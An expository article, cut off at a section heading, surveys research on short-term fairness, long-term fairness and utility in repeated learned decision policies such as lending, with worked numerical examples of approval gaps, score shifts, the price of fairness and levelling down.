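# Short-term fairness, long-term fairness and utility in learned decision policies: the trade-offs and how they have been measured

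## Repeated decisions and the three things asked of them

A learned decision policy is a rule, fitted to data or found by trial and error, that gives each person a decision or a probability of one. Lenders use these policies to approve loans, and employers use them to screen applicants. Research on their fairness began with a single batch of people and a single round of decisions. But many real policies decide repeatedly about the same population, and each round changes the people who turn up for the next. A policy can then look fair in every round while the differences between groups grow. A policy that narrows those differences may cost the decision-maker money or treat people unequally in the meantime.

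Suppose a bank lends to two groups, one with lower average credit scores than the other. When a borrower repays, the bank earns interest and the borrower's score rises. When a borrower defaults, the bank loses money and the score falls. People who get no loan keep the same score, though in reality a refused application can lower it slightly. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) uses this as its running example, and much later research uses some version of it. Next year many of the same people apply again, with scores that depend on the bank's earlier lending decisions. If most borrowers in the lower-scoring group repaid, the group has better scores and more of its members get loans. If many defaulted, the group is worse off than if the bank had refused them. If the bank lent to very few people in the group, the group's scores barely change while the other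 group's borrowers build up a record of repayment.

Modellers make different assumptions about how a decision can affect people. In *Fairness with Dynamics*, Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019) assume that a refusal can harm the applicant, who may turn to more expensive credit and become less able to repay. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) tracks wealth and lets the share of a group that applies depend on the decisions the group has seen so far. These assumptions matter because most of the evidence about long-run effects comes from such models and simulators.

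Applicants and regulators want the bank to treat the two groups equally in this year's decisions. This is short-term fairness, meaning equal treatment of groups by the decisions at one step or in a short window of steps. Society has a stake in where the groups stand after many years of lending. This is long-term fairness, meaning equality between groups in the state they reach after many decisions. The bank wants profit, which is its utility, the term for whatever the decision-maker gains. Hu and Zhang (2022), in *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, treat the three as separate requirements on one policy, which must minimise the institution's loss while staying within one limit on unfairness at each step and another on unfairness at the end. For the requirement at each step, they cite the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US statute of 1974, which they describe as barring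 race, age or religion from influencing a lending decision.

### Scores, thresholds and equal treatment

Models of lending usually describe an applicant only by a score and a group, defined by race or gender for instance. The score reflects the applicant's qualification, which is the chance that she would repay a loan. Liu and colleagues assume that the score carries all the relevant information, so two people with the same score are equally likely to repay, whatever their group. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, let qualification depend on the group as well as the score.

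A threshold policy approves everyone whose score reaches a cut-off. A bank that cares only about profit sets the cut-off at its break-even point, the score at which expected interest equals expected losses. Since a default typically costs more than a repaid loan earns, borrowers at that score must be more likely to repay than to default. Under Liu and colleagues' assumption, the same cut-off is most profitable for both groups, and it will usually approve a smaller share of the group with lower scores.

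Whether that counts as unequal treatment depends on the definition. Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive decisions across groups. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) objected that a bank could meet this requirement by lending to creditworthy people in one group and uncreditworthy people in the other, as long as the percentages match. They also objected that, where repayment rates differ between groups, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor, with which the bank would lend to exactly those who would repay. They proposed equal opportunity instead, which requires equal rates of positive decisions among the qualified members of each group, meaning here the people who would repay. A perfect predictor meets this requirement. In their case study of FICO credit scores in the US, equal opportunity cost the lender less than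 demographic parity did.

When the groups' scores differ, either definition will generally lead the bank to set a separate cut-off for each group, and Liu and colleagues note that such cut-offs may face legal challenge. "Equal treatment" in this literature therefore means equality in the pattern of approvals, and to achieve it a bank may have to approve one applicant and reject another with the same score.

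### From one round to many

According to Gohar, Tang and colleagues' 2024 survey, *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, researchers first went beyond single decisions by studying pipelines. In a hiring pipeline, for example, one rule draws up a shortlist and another picks from it. Candidates may drop out, but the decisions do not change the ones who remain.

Hu and Chen (2017), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, present a mathematical model in which workers decide how much to invest in education. Investing costs less for members of a group with a good record at work, so two groups with identical abilities can settle into a lasting state in which one invests less and employers hire fewer of its members. This inequality persists even if employers look only at investment and treat equal investments equally. Hu and Chen propose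 a parity rule at the entry level only. The rule improves the weaker group's record, which lowers the cost of investment for later entrants, until the groups are equal and the rule is no longer needed.

In 2018, Liu and colleagues reported a less reassuring result, based on theory and an experiment on FICO data. After one round of feedback, imposing either definition of equal treatment can raise the disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. They studied only one round because changes in the wider economy might outweigh the effect of any lending rule over longer periods. The same concern applies to most of the long simulations that came later.

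*ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) introduced a Google tool for running such simulations over many steps. One early finding was that a lender can equalise approval rates among creditworthy applicants every year and still have unequal rates over the whole period, because the approval rate and each group's number of creditworthy applicants both change from year to year. Researchers use simulations partly for ethical reasons. *Simulating Eutopia* points out that a lender would have to deploy rules it expects to fail in order to measure long-term harm directly. Existing credit datasets are little help because each records what happened under one fixed acceptance rule.

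Much of this work uses a mathematical model called the Markov decision process. Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023), in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, break it into states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after an action, and a reward for each action in each state. For the bank, the state is an applicant's group and score, the action is to approve or refuse, and the reward is profit. The transition probabilities describe how repayment and default change scores. In a Markov process, what happens next depends only on the present state and action, so an old default matters only if the score still reflects it. If the bank knows the rewards and transition probabilities, it can calculate its best policy. Otherwise, it can use reinforcement learning, which means trying actions, observing the rewards and adjusting the policy to raise the total reward over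 time. Outside a simulator, this would mean making loans to real people who might default.

That total usually discounts future rewards, multiplying a reward's weight by a fixed discount factor for each round of delay. At a factor of 0.9, profit ten rounds away counts for about a third as much as profit now. A bank with a higher factor gives more weight to later profit, so it has some reason of its own to care what happens to its applicants. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues, 2016) gives a parallel example from hiring, where recruiting people from unfamiliar backgrounds may lower a firm's productivity at first but bring it a stronger pool of applicants later.

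### Why meeting one demand does not meet the others

Hu, Lear and Zhang (2024), in *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning*, treat short-term and long-term fairness as distinct requirements that may not align. They define short-term fairness in terms of the policy's decisions about the people who take part in a given period, and long-term fairness in terms of people's features, such as scores, which should have the same distribution in both groups at a late stage.

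Suppose the bank sets separate cut-offs so that approval rates match. This does not ensure that the low-scoring group's scores rise faster than the other group's, and they may fall if the lower cut-off brings in borrowers who default. Conversely, a bank could close the gap by favouring the low-scoring group for years, but it would be treating the groups unequally throughout. Hu and Zhang note that equal treatment at each step does not correct past discrimination in the population, and that equality at the end places no limit on bias along the way. Profit is a separate aim from both. The profit-maximising cut-off approves the groups at whatever rates their scores produce and, in the simple model, leaves rejected people's scores unchanged.

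Hu and Zhang tested this on synthetic data that simulated five steps of lending. A model trained for equal opportunity kept its short-term gap at 0.02 or below throughout, but its long-term gap, which they measure as the difference in approval chances that comes through applicants' accumulated financial status, grew from 0.08 to 0.35. With no fairness constraint, the long-term gap ended at 0.34. The model they trained for both kinds of fairness reduced both gaps to 0.002 by the last step, but its accuracy, their proxy for utility, was then 0.69, compared with 0.92 without constraints. Some of the widening is probably built into the simulator, because it adds 1.0 to the financial status of one group's members at every step and only 0.2 to the other's, whatever the bank decides.

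Hu and colleagues' lending simulation separates profit from fairness more clearly, because the policies it compared earned the bank similar rewards. One policy, whose long-run objective included equal opportunity, kept its short-term gap below 0.1, but the distance between the two groups' score distributions grew over time. Another policy, trained to reduce that distance as well, did reduce it.

Short-term fairness, long-term fairness and utility are distinct demands, but they need not conflict. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) reports that fairness constraints often force a strict trade-off with utility in a single round. The trade-off is less settled over more than one round. Valdrighi and colleagues show, in a mathematical model of lending, that a fairer policy can sometimes also leave the lender better off when each policy is judged on the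 population it produces. For a kind of fairness that never lowers any group's approval rate, the condition is that accepting disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point leaves them in a state less costly to the lender than rejecting them would.

Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, argue that it may be possible to reconcile short-term and long-term fairness. They also cite an earlier result in which a ban on using group membership directly in decisions hindered long-term fairness. This raises a legal difficulty because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as Hu and Zhang describe it, is roughly that kind of ban.

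### Equal states or equal rewards

Researchers disagree about what long-term fairness should equalise. One alternative to defining it by states is to add up the benefits that people receive in each round. Wen and colleagues count each loan as a benefit to the applicant, separate from the bank's profit, and consider a policy fair if members of both groups receive the same discounted total on average. Chi, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes*, call the general version return parity, which requires both groups to have approximately the same expected discounted sum of rewards. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024) defines demographic parity itself as similar returns across groups.

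A policy can be fair under one reading and unfair under the other. Suppose the bank lends to both groups at the same rate for twenty years, but borrowers in one group default more often. The policy passes the test of equal rewards because members of both groups have had equally many loans, yet the groups' scores have moved apart. Hu and colleagues object to the reward reading for much the same reason, arguing that it resembles the one-round notions and misses how long-term fairness differs from them. Discounting adds to the difference between the readings because it gives the early rounds the most weight, whereas the reading by states depends on where the groups end up.

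Much also depends on what counts as a reward. If the reward to an applicant is the change in her score, the undiscounted total is her final score minus her first. Lear and Zhang use a similar measure, asking that members of each group have the same expected total gain in qualification. Their measure falls between the two readings, since equal gains from unequal starting points leave the original gap intact.

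Jabbari and colleagues call an algorithm fair if it favours one action over another only when the favoured action has the higher long-term reward for the decision-maker. At least one of the decision-maker's best policies is always fair by this definition, so fairness doesn't reduce reward once learning is over. But learning under this constraint can take a number of rounds exponential in the number of states. The definition mostly removes the conflict between fairness and utility, but it doesn't mention groups, so it doesn't require them to end up equal.

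In some situations, no policy can achieve return parity. Chi and colleagues give the example of two groups that start in different states, only one of which pays a reward, where no action ever moves anyone to another state. Equality of states is also impossible in this example, and it has the further weakness that two groups satisfy it when both their scores have collapsed to the same low level. Liu and colleagues avoid that problem by tracking whether the disadvantaged group's own average score rises or falls, though this average can rise while the gap between the groups widens.

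## How each of the three is measured

A small invented example is enough to compare the usual measures of short-term fairness, long-term fairness and utility. A bank makes loans to people from two groups of equal size, A and B, and everyone has a score of 500, 600 or 700. In A, 20% of people score 500, 30% score 600 and 50% score 700. In B, 50% score 500, 30% score 600 and 20% score 700. The average score is 630 in A and 570 in B. In both groups, the probability of repaying a loan is 0.5 at a score of 500, 0.7 at 600 and 0.9 at 700. A repaid loan earns the bank 1 unit and adds 75 points to the borrower's score. A default costs the bank 4 units and takes 150 points off. People who get no loan keep their scores.

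At 700, the bank expects to earn 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 per loan, and the borrower expects to gain 0.9 × 75 − 0.1 × 150 = 52.5 points. At 600, the bank expects to lose 0.5, but the borrower still expects to gain 7.5 points. At 500, the bank expects to lose 1.5 and the borrower 37.5 points. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* calls the case at 700 "profitable and improving", the case at 600 "investment candidates" and the case at 500 "unprofitable and degrading". The bank's and the borrower's interests conflict only at 600. In this example, the bank never expects to profit from a loan that lowers the borrower's expected score. Liu and colleagues assume this holds in general, because a bank risks the whole sum and can gain only the interest.

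### Gaps in approval

Let s(x) be the share of a group with score x, and d(x) the probability that the policy approves a member of that group with that score. Then:

approval rate = Σ s(x) · d(x)

approval gap = | approval rate of A − approval rate of B |

Demographic parity means an approval gap of zero. The profit-maximising policy lends only at 700, so it approves 50% of A and 20% of B, a gap of 30 percentage points.

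Equal opportunity uses the true positive rate, which is the approval rate among people who would repay. With r(x) for the chance of repayment:

true positive rate = Σ s(x) · r(x) · d(x) / Σ s(x) · r(x)

In group A, 76% of people would repay, and 45% would repay and also get a loan. The policy therefore lends to 0.45 / 0.76, or 59%, of those who would repay. In group B the rate is 0.18 / 0.64, or 28%, so the gap is 31 points. A real bank can only estimate this gap, because it never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid.

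Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, treat both measures as versions of one formula. Each measure compares the average approval probability between groups, taken over either everyone in each group or only its qualified members.

A researcher can compute either gap at each step if a step includes many people. In the lending simulator that Hu and colleagues used, only one person applies at each step, so they computed the equal opportunity gap over a sliding window of the latest 300 steps. In their epidemic simulation, "equal opportunity" instead compares two communities by the number of vaccines given divided by the number of new infections plus one. That ratio can exceed 1, so a gap of 0.05 there isn't comparable with a gap of 0.05 in lending.

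### Where the groups end up

The simplest measure of a policy's effect on a group is the change in its average score. If c(x) is the expected change for a borrower with score x, then:

change in mean = Σ s(x) · d(x) · c(x)

Under the profit-maximising policy, A's mean rises by 0.5 × 52.5 = 26.25 points, to 656.25, and B's rises by 0.2 × 52.5 = 10.5 points, to 580.5. Both groups are better off, but the state gap, measured as the difference of means, widens from 60 to 75.75 points.

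Liu and colleagues say a policy does active harm when it lowers a group's mean score, and relative harm when the mean ends up lower than under the profit-maximising policy. They plot the change in the mean against the share of the group that the bank approves, starting with the highest scores. For group B, the gain peaks at 12.75 points at an approval rate of 50%, where everyone with a score of 600 or 700 has a loan. Beyond that, the bank also lends to people with a score of 500, and the gain shrinks. At 56% it has fallen to 10.5 points, the same as under the profit-maximising policy, so any higher rate does relative harm. Rates above 84% also do active harm.

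Two groups can have the same mean score but different distributions. If half of one group scores 500 and half scores 700, while everyone in the other group scores 600, the difference of means is zero. The Wasserstein distance between the two groups is 100 points, because every person in one group would have to move 100 points to reproduce the other group's distribution. In the worked example, the smallest change that turns B's starting distribution into A's is to move 30% of the group from 500 to 700, so the distance is 0.3 × 200 = 60 points. This equals the difference of means, as it always does when one group has at least as large a share of its members above every possible cut-off as the other.

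Zhang and colleagues measure the state gap by qualification rates, meaning the share of each group that is qualified. In the example these start at 76% and 64%, a gap of 12 points. Their model updates the rate as follows:

next rate = (current rate × share of the qualified who stay qualified) + ((1 − current rate) × share of the unqualified who become qualified)

The policy matters because being approved or refused changes both of these shares. The long-run measure is the gap between the groups' qualification rates at equilibrium, when the rates have stopped changing. Suppose, for simplicity, that the shares are constant. If both groups keep 90% of their qualified members in each round, but 20% of the unqualified become qualified in one group and only 10% in the other, the groups' qualification rates settle at 67% and 50%, whatever they were at the start. In the lending example, people's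 scores change and the link between score and repayment is fixed. Zhang and colleagues instead fix the distribution of scores among the qualified and among the unqualified, and let people move between the two categories.

The survey by Gohar and colleagues also covers measures of effort. One of them, equal recourse, compares the average distance from approval among the rejected members of each group. Under the profit-maximising policy, rejected people fall short of the cut-off by an average of 140 points in A and 162.5 points in B.

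### Utility and the price of fairness

Utility in a single round is the bank's expected profit, averaged over everybody, including the people it refuses. If u(x) is the expected profit from a loan at score x:

utility = Σ over groups (group's share of the population × Σ s(x) · d(x) · u(x))

For the profit-maximising policy, this comes to 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.5) + 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.175 per person. Researchers add up the profits from many rounds, with or without discounting.

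The price of fairness puts utility and fairness into one figure:

price of fairness = 1 − (best utility under the fairness requirement / best utility without it)

If a regulator requires demographic parity, the bank can approve half of each group, which means lending to everyone in B who scores 600 or 700. Its profit falls to 0.10 per person, so the price is 1 − 0.10 / 0.175, or 43%. The bank can also approve 20% of each group, which means choosing by lottery among A's applicants at 700 and refusing most of them. This also earns 0.10 per person, as does any common approval rate between 20% and 50%. No other common rate earns as much.

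| Policy | Approval, A / B | True positive rate, A / B | Utility | Price | Mean after, A / B | State gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-maximising | 50% / 20% | 59% / 28% | 0.175 | – | 656.25 / 580.5 | 75.75 |
| Approve half of each group | 50% / 50% | 59% / 61% | 0.10 | 43% | 656.25 / 582.75 | 73.5 |
| Approve 20% of each group | 20% / 20% | 24% / 28% | 0.10 | 43% | 640.5 / 580.5 | 60 |
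| Best under equal opportunity | 23.75% / 20% | 28% / 28% | 0.109 | 37.5% | 642.5 / 580.5 | 62 |

Approving half of each group and approving 20% of each both produce an approval gap of zero at the same cost to the bank, but they leave the groups in different states. If the bank approves half, B gains slightly and the state gap is 73.5. If it approves 20%, the state gap returns to its starting value of 60, but only because A's members miss out on loans that most of them would have repaid, while B ends up exactly where the profit-maximising policy would have left it.

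The tie between these policies comes from the round numbers. Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, worked out which way a bank will go in a simpler model, where it can tell exactly who is qualified. To equalise approval rates, it can turn away qualified people from the better-off group, which they call under-acceptance, or approve unqualified people from the worse-off group, which they call over-acceptance. It chooses under-acceptance if

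(better-off group's population share × gain from a qualified person) − (worse-off group's share × loss from an unqualified person)

is negative, and over-acceptance if it is positive. In the lending example, the corresponding figures are the gain of 0.5 at a score of 700 and the loss of 0.5 at 600, so the result is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0. If A made up 60% of the population, the bank would approve half of each group. If A made up 40%, it would approve 20% of each.

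Papers use "price of fairness" to mean either the price for a particular population or the worst case over all possible populations and payoffs. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* defines it as the worst case and proves theorems about that, but its experiments report the price for particular populations. It also uses a different fairness requirement, under which the difference of means after the decision must not exceed a chosen limit. A price means little unless the fairness requirement is stated with it. If the limit in the worked example is 60 points, the bank's best policy is to approve 20% of each group, and the price is again 43%.

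Another common summary is the utility lost per unit of gap closed. Compared with the profit-maximising policy, approving half of each group lowers profit by 0.075 and narrows the state gap by 2.25 points, a loss of 0.033 per point. Approving 20% of each group lowers profit by the same amount but narrows the gap by 15.75 points, a loss of 0.005 per point. By this measure, refusing loans to A is seven times as efficient as lending to B. The result also depends on the baseline. Compared with the gap of 60 before any lending, approving half of each group widens the gap by 13.5 points.

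A Pareto frontier keeps the objectives separate rather than combining them into a ratio. It plots the policies that can't improve on one objective without doing worse on another. Which policies these are depends on the objectives the researcher includes. With utility and the two gaps as objectives, approving half of each group isn't on the frontier, because approving 20% of each does equally well on utility and the approval gap and better on the state gap. Adding B's mean score as an objective puts approving half of each group on the frontier, because it does better on that score than approving 20%.

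### Levelling down

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that standard fairness methods routinely cause what philosophers and lawyers call levelling down, which is achieving equality by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone else. They trace this to fairness definitions that require groups to be treated equally but don't specify how well. Demographic parity, for example, is satisfied if a classifier approves everyone, no one, or the same share of each group. Developers then pick the most accurate classifier that meets the requirement, and accuracy falls least when the classifier changes its least certain decisions in both groups, approving more people in one and fewer in the other.

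They ran the introductory examples of two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on standard real datasets with a single round of decisions. Both toolkits raised the rate for the disadvantaged group and lowered it for the advantaged group. They also cite computer vision research in which most fairness methods narrowed the equal opportunity gap but lowered the average true positive rate in every group. Studies often report only the difference between groups, so readers can't tell whether each group's rate rose or fell.

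Mittelstadt and colleagues object only to losses for the better-off group that do nothing for the disadvantaged group. If a bank had money for only a fixed number of loans, refusing some of A's applicants would free loans for B, so the objection would not apply. The 20% policy is a pure case of the losses they object to. The equal opportunity policy in the table is another, since the bank meets the requirement most cheaply by cutting A's approval rate from 50% to 23.75% and leaving B's unchanged.

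Limiting the state gap doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse. Refusing a loan to someone in A at 700 costs the bank 0.5 and prevents a gain of 52.5 points. Lending to someone in B at 600 also costs 0.5 but adds only 7.5 points. So a bank that has to narrow the gap as cheaply as possible will start by refusing A's best applicants. Once it has refused them all, its next cheapest step is to lend to A's members at 500, whose scores will probably fall. The *Price of Fairness* paper considers only "non-degrading" policies, which never approve anyone whose loan would be bad for both the bank and the borrower. This restriction rules out the loans at 500 but not the refusals.

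Levelling down may do lasting damage over many rounds. In a mathematical analysis, Mouzannar and colleagues found that repeated under-acceptance makes the groups equally qualified under fairly general conditions. However, the institution's long-run utility is then no higher than without a constraint, and possibly lower, because the population may be less qualified. Over-acceptance has no such guarantee of equality, but when it does make the groups equally qualified, long-run utility is at least as high as without a constraint.

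Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that levelling down is rarely justifiable in the decisions people now use machine learning for. They propose minimum rates for each group instead of equal rates. In the worked example, requiring the bank to approve at least half of each group would break the tie, but the price would still be 43%. A simpler precaution is to report each group's approval rate and mean score alongside the gaps.

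### From the distance between groups to the approval gap

Hu and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance as their long-term measure because it limits how unequal later approvals can be. Let h(x) be the probability that a decision rule approves someone with score x, with the same h for both groups. Suppose the rule is smooth, in the sense that there is a number L, its Lipschitz constant, such that

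| h(x) − h(y) | ≤ L × | x − y |

for any two scores x and y. If W is the Wasserstein distance between the groups' score distributions, then

approval gap ≤ L × W

To prove this, we pair each member of A with a member of B in any way, or pair equal shares of each group if their sizes differ. The approval gap is the absolute difference between the averages of h in A and B, so it equals the absolute value of the average of h(x) − h(y) over the pairs. This is no larger than the average of |h(x) − h(y)|, which by smoothness is no larger than L times the average score difference within pairs. This bound holds for every pairing, including the one with the smallest average score difference, and that smallest average is W.

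Hu and colleagues instead prove the bound from a general duality theorem. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) had already proved a similar bound for rules that treat similar people similarly, and noted that an argument from pairings would also work. It calls the distance the earthmover distance.

The approval gap can equal the bound. Suppose the bank approves nobody at 500, half of the people at 600 and everyone at 700. The approval probability rises from 0 to 1 over 200 points, so L is 0.005, and with W at 60 the gap can be at most 0.30. The actual rates are 65% in A and 35% in B, so the gap is 0.30.

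The bound does not apply to a sharp threshold, because the approval probability jumps from 0 to 1 at a single score and no finite L works. If everyone in A scores 650, everyone in B scores 649 and the cut-off is 650, the groups are 1 point apart but the approval gap is 100%. The bound also does not apply to group-specific rules, because its proof compares h(x) with h(y) for the same function h. If the bank uses a different function for each group, it could approve everyone in A and no one in B even when the two groups have identical scores and the distance between them is zero.

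These exceptions cover much of the field. The profit-maximising cut-off is a sharp threshold, and the separate cut-offs a bank uses to meet a fairness requirement are both sharp and group-specific. Hu and colleagues generally let the policies they train use group membership as an input, and the bound doesn't apply to policies that do. The bound is better understood as describing what any smooth, group-blind rule would do if someone introduced it later. Even then, it doesn't limit the approval gap if L × W is 1 or more.

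They also give a bound for equal opportunity:

true positive rate gap ≤ (L + K) × W / share of people who are qualified

K is the Lipschitz constant of the function that links scores to qualification. The proof assumes that the two groups already have equal qualification rates, but in the worked example the rates are 76% and 64%, so this second bound doesn't apply.

### Windows, horizons and averages

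Two studies can use the same fairness formula and still report figures that aren't comparable, because they apply it over different periods. Torres, Zehtabi and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Fairness in Decision Making Problems*, give an example about individuals rather than groups. Over four semesters, one lecturer has taught 8.5 courses and another 3.5, and the department has three more to assign for the fifth. Fairness is 1 minus the ratio of the difference in load to the total load. Splitting the new courses evenly scores 1.00 for the fifth semester but 0.67 over all five. Giving all three to the second lecturer scores 0 for the fifth semester and 0.87 over all five.

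Discounting the past changes the result again. If the department splits courses evenly from then on, the first lecturer will always have taught five more courses than the second. But with a discount factor of 0.5 per semester, the score reaches 0.99 after five semesters, and with a factor of 0.9 it takes 26. The score improves because the measure gives less and less weight to the old imbalance, even though the imbalance remains.

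A gap measured over a short window also partly reflects chance. In the worked example, a window of 300 applicants contains about 114 people from A and 96 from B who would repay. If a policy approves each of them with probability one half, regardless of group, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.055 between the groups' true positive rates. Hu and colleagues' training method treats a short-term gap above 0.05 as too large, so with windows of this size a policy could exceed that limit by chance. A longer window reduces the noise, but it can hide the bank favouring one group for a period and then the other.

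The horizon has a similar effect on the price of fairness. Suppose a fair policy earns 0.10 in the first round, against 0.175 for a short-sighted bank that maximises each round's profit separately, but then earns 0.01 more than that bank in every later round because more applicants are creditworthy. The fair policy's total profit is 43% lower than the bank's after one round, 4% lower after five and about 1% higher after ten. With a discount factor of 0.8, the later gains never make up for the initial loss. The price can be negative only because the baseline is short-sighted. It can't fall below zero when the baseline is the best policy for the whole horizon, but that policy is usually much harder to find, and simulations often use the short-sighted one instead.

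Most simulation studies report averages over repeated runs. Hu and colleagues averaged over 10 runs for lending and 200 for the epidemic. If a gap favours group A by 10 points in one run and group B by 10 points in another, the average signed gap is zero and the average absolute gap is 10 points. Averaging over more runs evens out chance variation in signed gaps, but it doesn't remove the upward bias that small windows cause in absolute gaps.

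The multi-round experiment in the *Price of Fairness* paper simulated a million people for 100 steps and averaged over 5 runs, with error bars too small to see. Such error bars reflect only the simulator's randomness, and the assumptions may matter far more. If a default in the worked example took off 250 points instead of 150, the bank's profits would be unchanged and approving half of each group would still have a price of 43%. But B's mean would rise by only 1.75 points, compared with 8.5 under the profit-maximising policy, so B would be better off without the extra loans.

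## Why equal treatment at each step can leave groups further apart

A loan that ends in default can leave the borrower worse off than no loan at all, so a rule that makes a bank lend more to a group can lower that group's credit scores. In 2018, Liu and colleagues proved this for one round of lending. Two papers from 2020, one based on simulation and the other mostly mathematical, followed the effects over many rounds. Much of the later research builds on these three papers. None of the three uses observations of real borrowers after a change in lending rules. Where they use real data, it consists of scores and repayment rates, and the researchers assume how a decision changes people afterwards.

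### Two break-even points

In Liu and colleagues' model, each group has a distribution of scores, and each score has a chance of repayment, r. The bank's expected profit u and the borrower's expected score change c both depend on r. With the payoffs from the earlier worked example:

u = 1 × r − 4 × (1 − r) = 5r − 4

c = 75 × r − 150 × (1 − r) = 225r − 150

The bank breaks even at a repayment chance of 0.8 and the borrower at 2/3. If the chance is between 2/3 and 0.8, a loan helps the borrower on average but loses the bank money. Below 2/3, a loan hurts both on average.

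Liu and colleagues assume that any loan the bank expects to profit from also raises the borrower's expected score. With payoffs of this form, that is true when the ratio of the loss from a default to the gain from a repaid loan is larger for the bank than for the borrower. Here the ratio is four for the bank and two for the borrower. Under this assumption, a profit-maximising bank can't lower any group's mean score, because it lends only where it expects a profit, and people who get no loan keep the score they had.

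The assumption could fail, for example if a default lowered the borrower's score by 350 points instead of 150. The repayment chance at which the borrower breaks even would then rise to 350/425, or 0.82. The bank would profit from lending to someone with a repayment chance of 0.81, but that person's score would fall on average. A lender with good collateral might be in this position, since it may lose little when a borrower defaults and loses a house.

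### The outcome curve

Liu and colleagues' outcome curve plots a group's mean score change against its approval rate. The bank approves people from the highest score downwards. This is best for both the bank and the group, because replacing an approved person with a refused person who has a higher score raises the bank's expected profit and the group's expected gain without changing the approval rate.

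The slope of the curve at any approval rate is the expected score change of the next person the bank would approve. As the rate rises, the next person's score gets lower, and so does the expected change. The slope therefore never increases, which makes the curve concave. It can rise to a peak and then fall, but it can't rise again.

Suppose we lower the repayment chance at a score of 600 from 0.7 to 0.6 and leave the rest of the worked example unchanged. A loan at 600 now lowers the borrower's score by 15 points and loses the bank 1 unit, on average. Group B's average score gain peaks at 10.5 points when the approval rate is 20% and only people with a score of 700 get loans. The gain falls to 6.0 points at an approval rate of 50% and to zero at 66%.

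The profit-maximising bank approves 20% of B, the rate that raises B's mean the most, by 10.5 points. If it has to meet demographic parity and approves half of each group, B's mean rises by only 6.0 points, a relative harm. Active harm, where B's mean falls, would begin if the bank approved more than 66% of B.

The bank could instead approve 20% of each group, as before, which would leave B's gain at 10.5 points. Going from 20% to 50% earns the bank 0.5 on each extra loan to A and loses 1 on each extra loan to B, so the increase is profitable only if A makes up more than two-thirds of the population. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The smaller the disadvantaged group, the more willing the bank is to make bad loans to it in order to keep lending to everyone else, so small minorities are most exposed to harm from overlending.

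### When equal opportunity does less harm

Suppose group A makes up 80% of the population and has higher scores than in the last example, with 70% of its members at 700, 20% at 600 and 10% at 500. Group B's scores and the repayment chances are unchanged.

| Policy | Approval, A / B | Change in B's mean | Growth in state gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-maximising | 70% / 20% | +10.5 | 26.25 |
| Demographic parity | 70% / 70% | −1.5 | 38.25 |
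| Equal opportunity | 52% / 50% | +6.0 | 21.5 |

Demographic parity now does active harm, because the bank lends to many people in B who have only an even chance of repaying. It also widens the state gap more than profit maximisation does. Equal opportunity still does relative harm, but B's mean rises. The gap grows least under equal opportunity, though largely because fewer people in A get loans.

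Liu and colleagues give conditions under which equal opportunity is safer than demographic parity. The groups' score distributions must have the same shape, with B's shifted downwards. The chance of repayment must rise linearly with the score, and lending to everyone in B with an above-average score must raise B's mean. Under these conditions, demographic parity lowers B's mean and equal opportunity raises it for a range of population shares, and whenever demographic parity raises B's mean, equal opportunity does too.

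Without these conditions, the order can reverse. If A made up 90% of the population in the example, the bank would meet equal opportunity by approving 74% of B, and B's mean score would fall by 3.0 points, twice the fall under demographic parity. Many of the people in B who would repay have low scores, so the bank has to lower its cutoff for B a long way to approve enough of them. Liu and colleagues conclude that no general rule can determine which requirement is better for the disadvantaged group.

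Equal opportunity can also make a bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no constraint. Suppose 30% of B has excellent scores and almost nobody else in the group would repay. A profit-maximising bank then approves most of B's good borrowers, perhaps a larger share than it approves of A's, even though it approves a smaller share of B than of A overall. To equalise the true positive rates, it may turn away good borrowers in B. Demographic parity never has this effect when the profit-maximising policy approves a smaller share of B than of A.

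### The experiment on credit scores

Liu and colleagues tested the model on 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, which ranged from 300 to 850. They compared white non-Hispanic borrowers with black borrowers, who made up 18% of their simulated population. People counted as having defaulted if they were at least 90 days late on a debt in the following 18 to 24 months. They estimated the chance of repayment at each score separately for each group, which departs from their theoretical assumption that the score carries all the relevant information. In their simulation, a borrower's score rose by 75 points after repayment and fell by 150 after default.

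The study considered two kinds of bank. When a default cost four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the mean score of black borrowers. Equal opportunity and profit maximisation did not, and their effects on that group's mean were similar. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, none of the three policies lowered the mean.

The stricter bank breaks even at a repayment chance of 10/11, or 0.91, while borrowers still break even at 2/3, or 0.67. Many people fall between these two points, so they would gain from a loan but can't get one from a bank that maximises profit. A fairness requirement that makes the bank lend more is likely to reach them first. With the less strict bank, the range runs only from 0.67 to 0.8, and demographic parity extended lending to people below it.

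The experiment shows that real score distributions can produce active harm under these payoffs. But it assumed the score changes and simulated only one round, so it can't establish that demographic parity would have harmed black borrowers in 2003.

### When the scores are wrong

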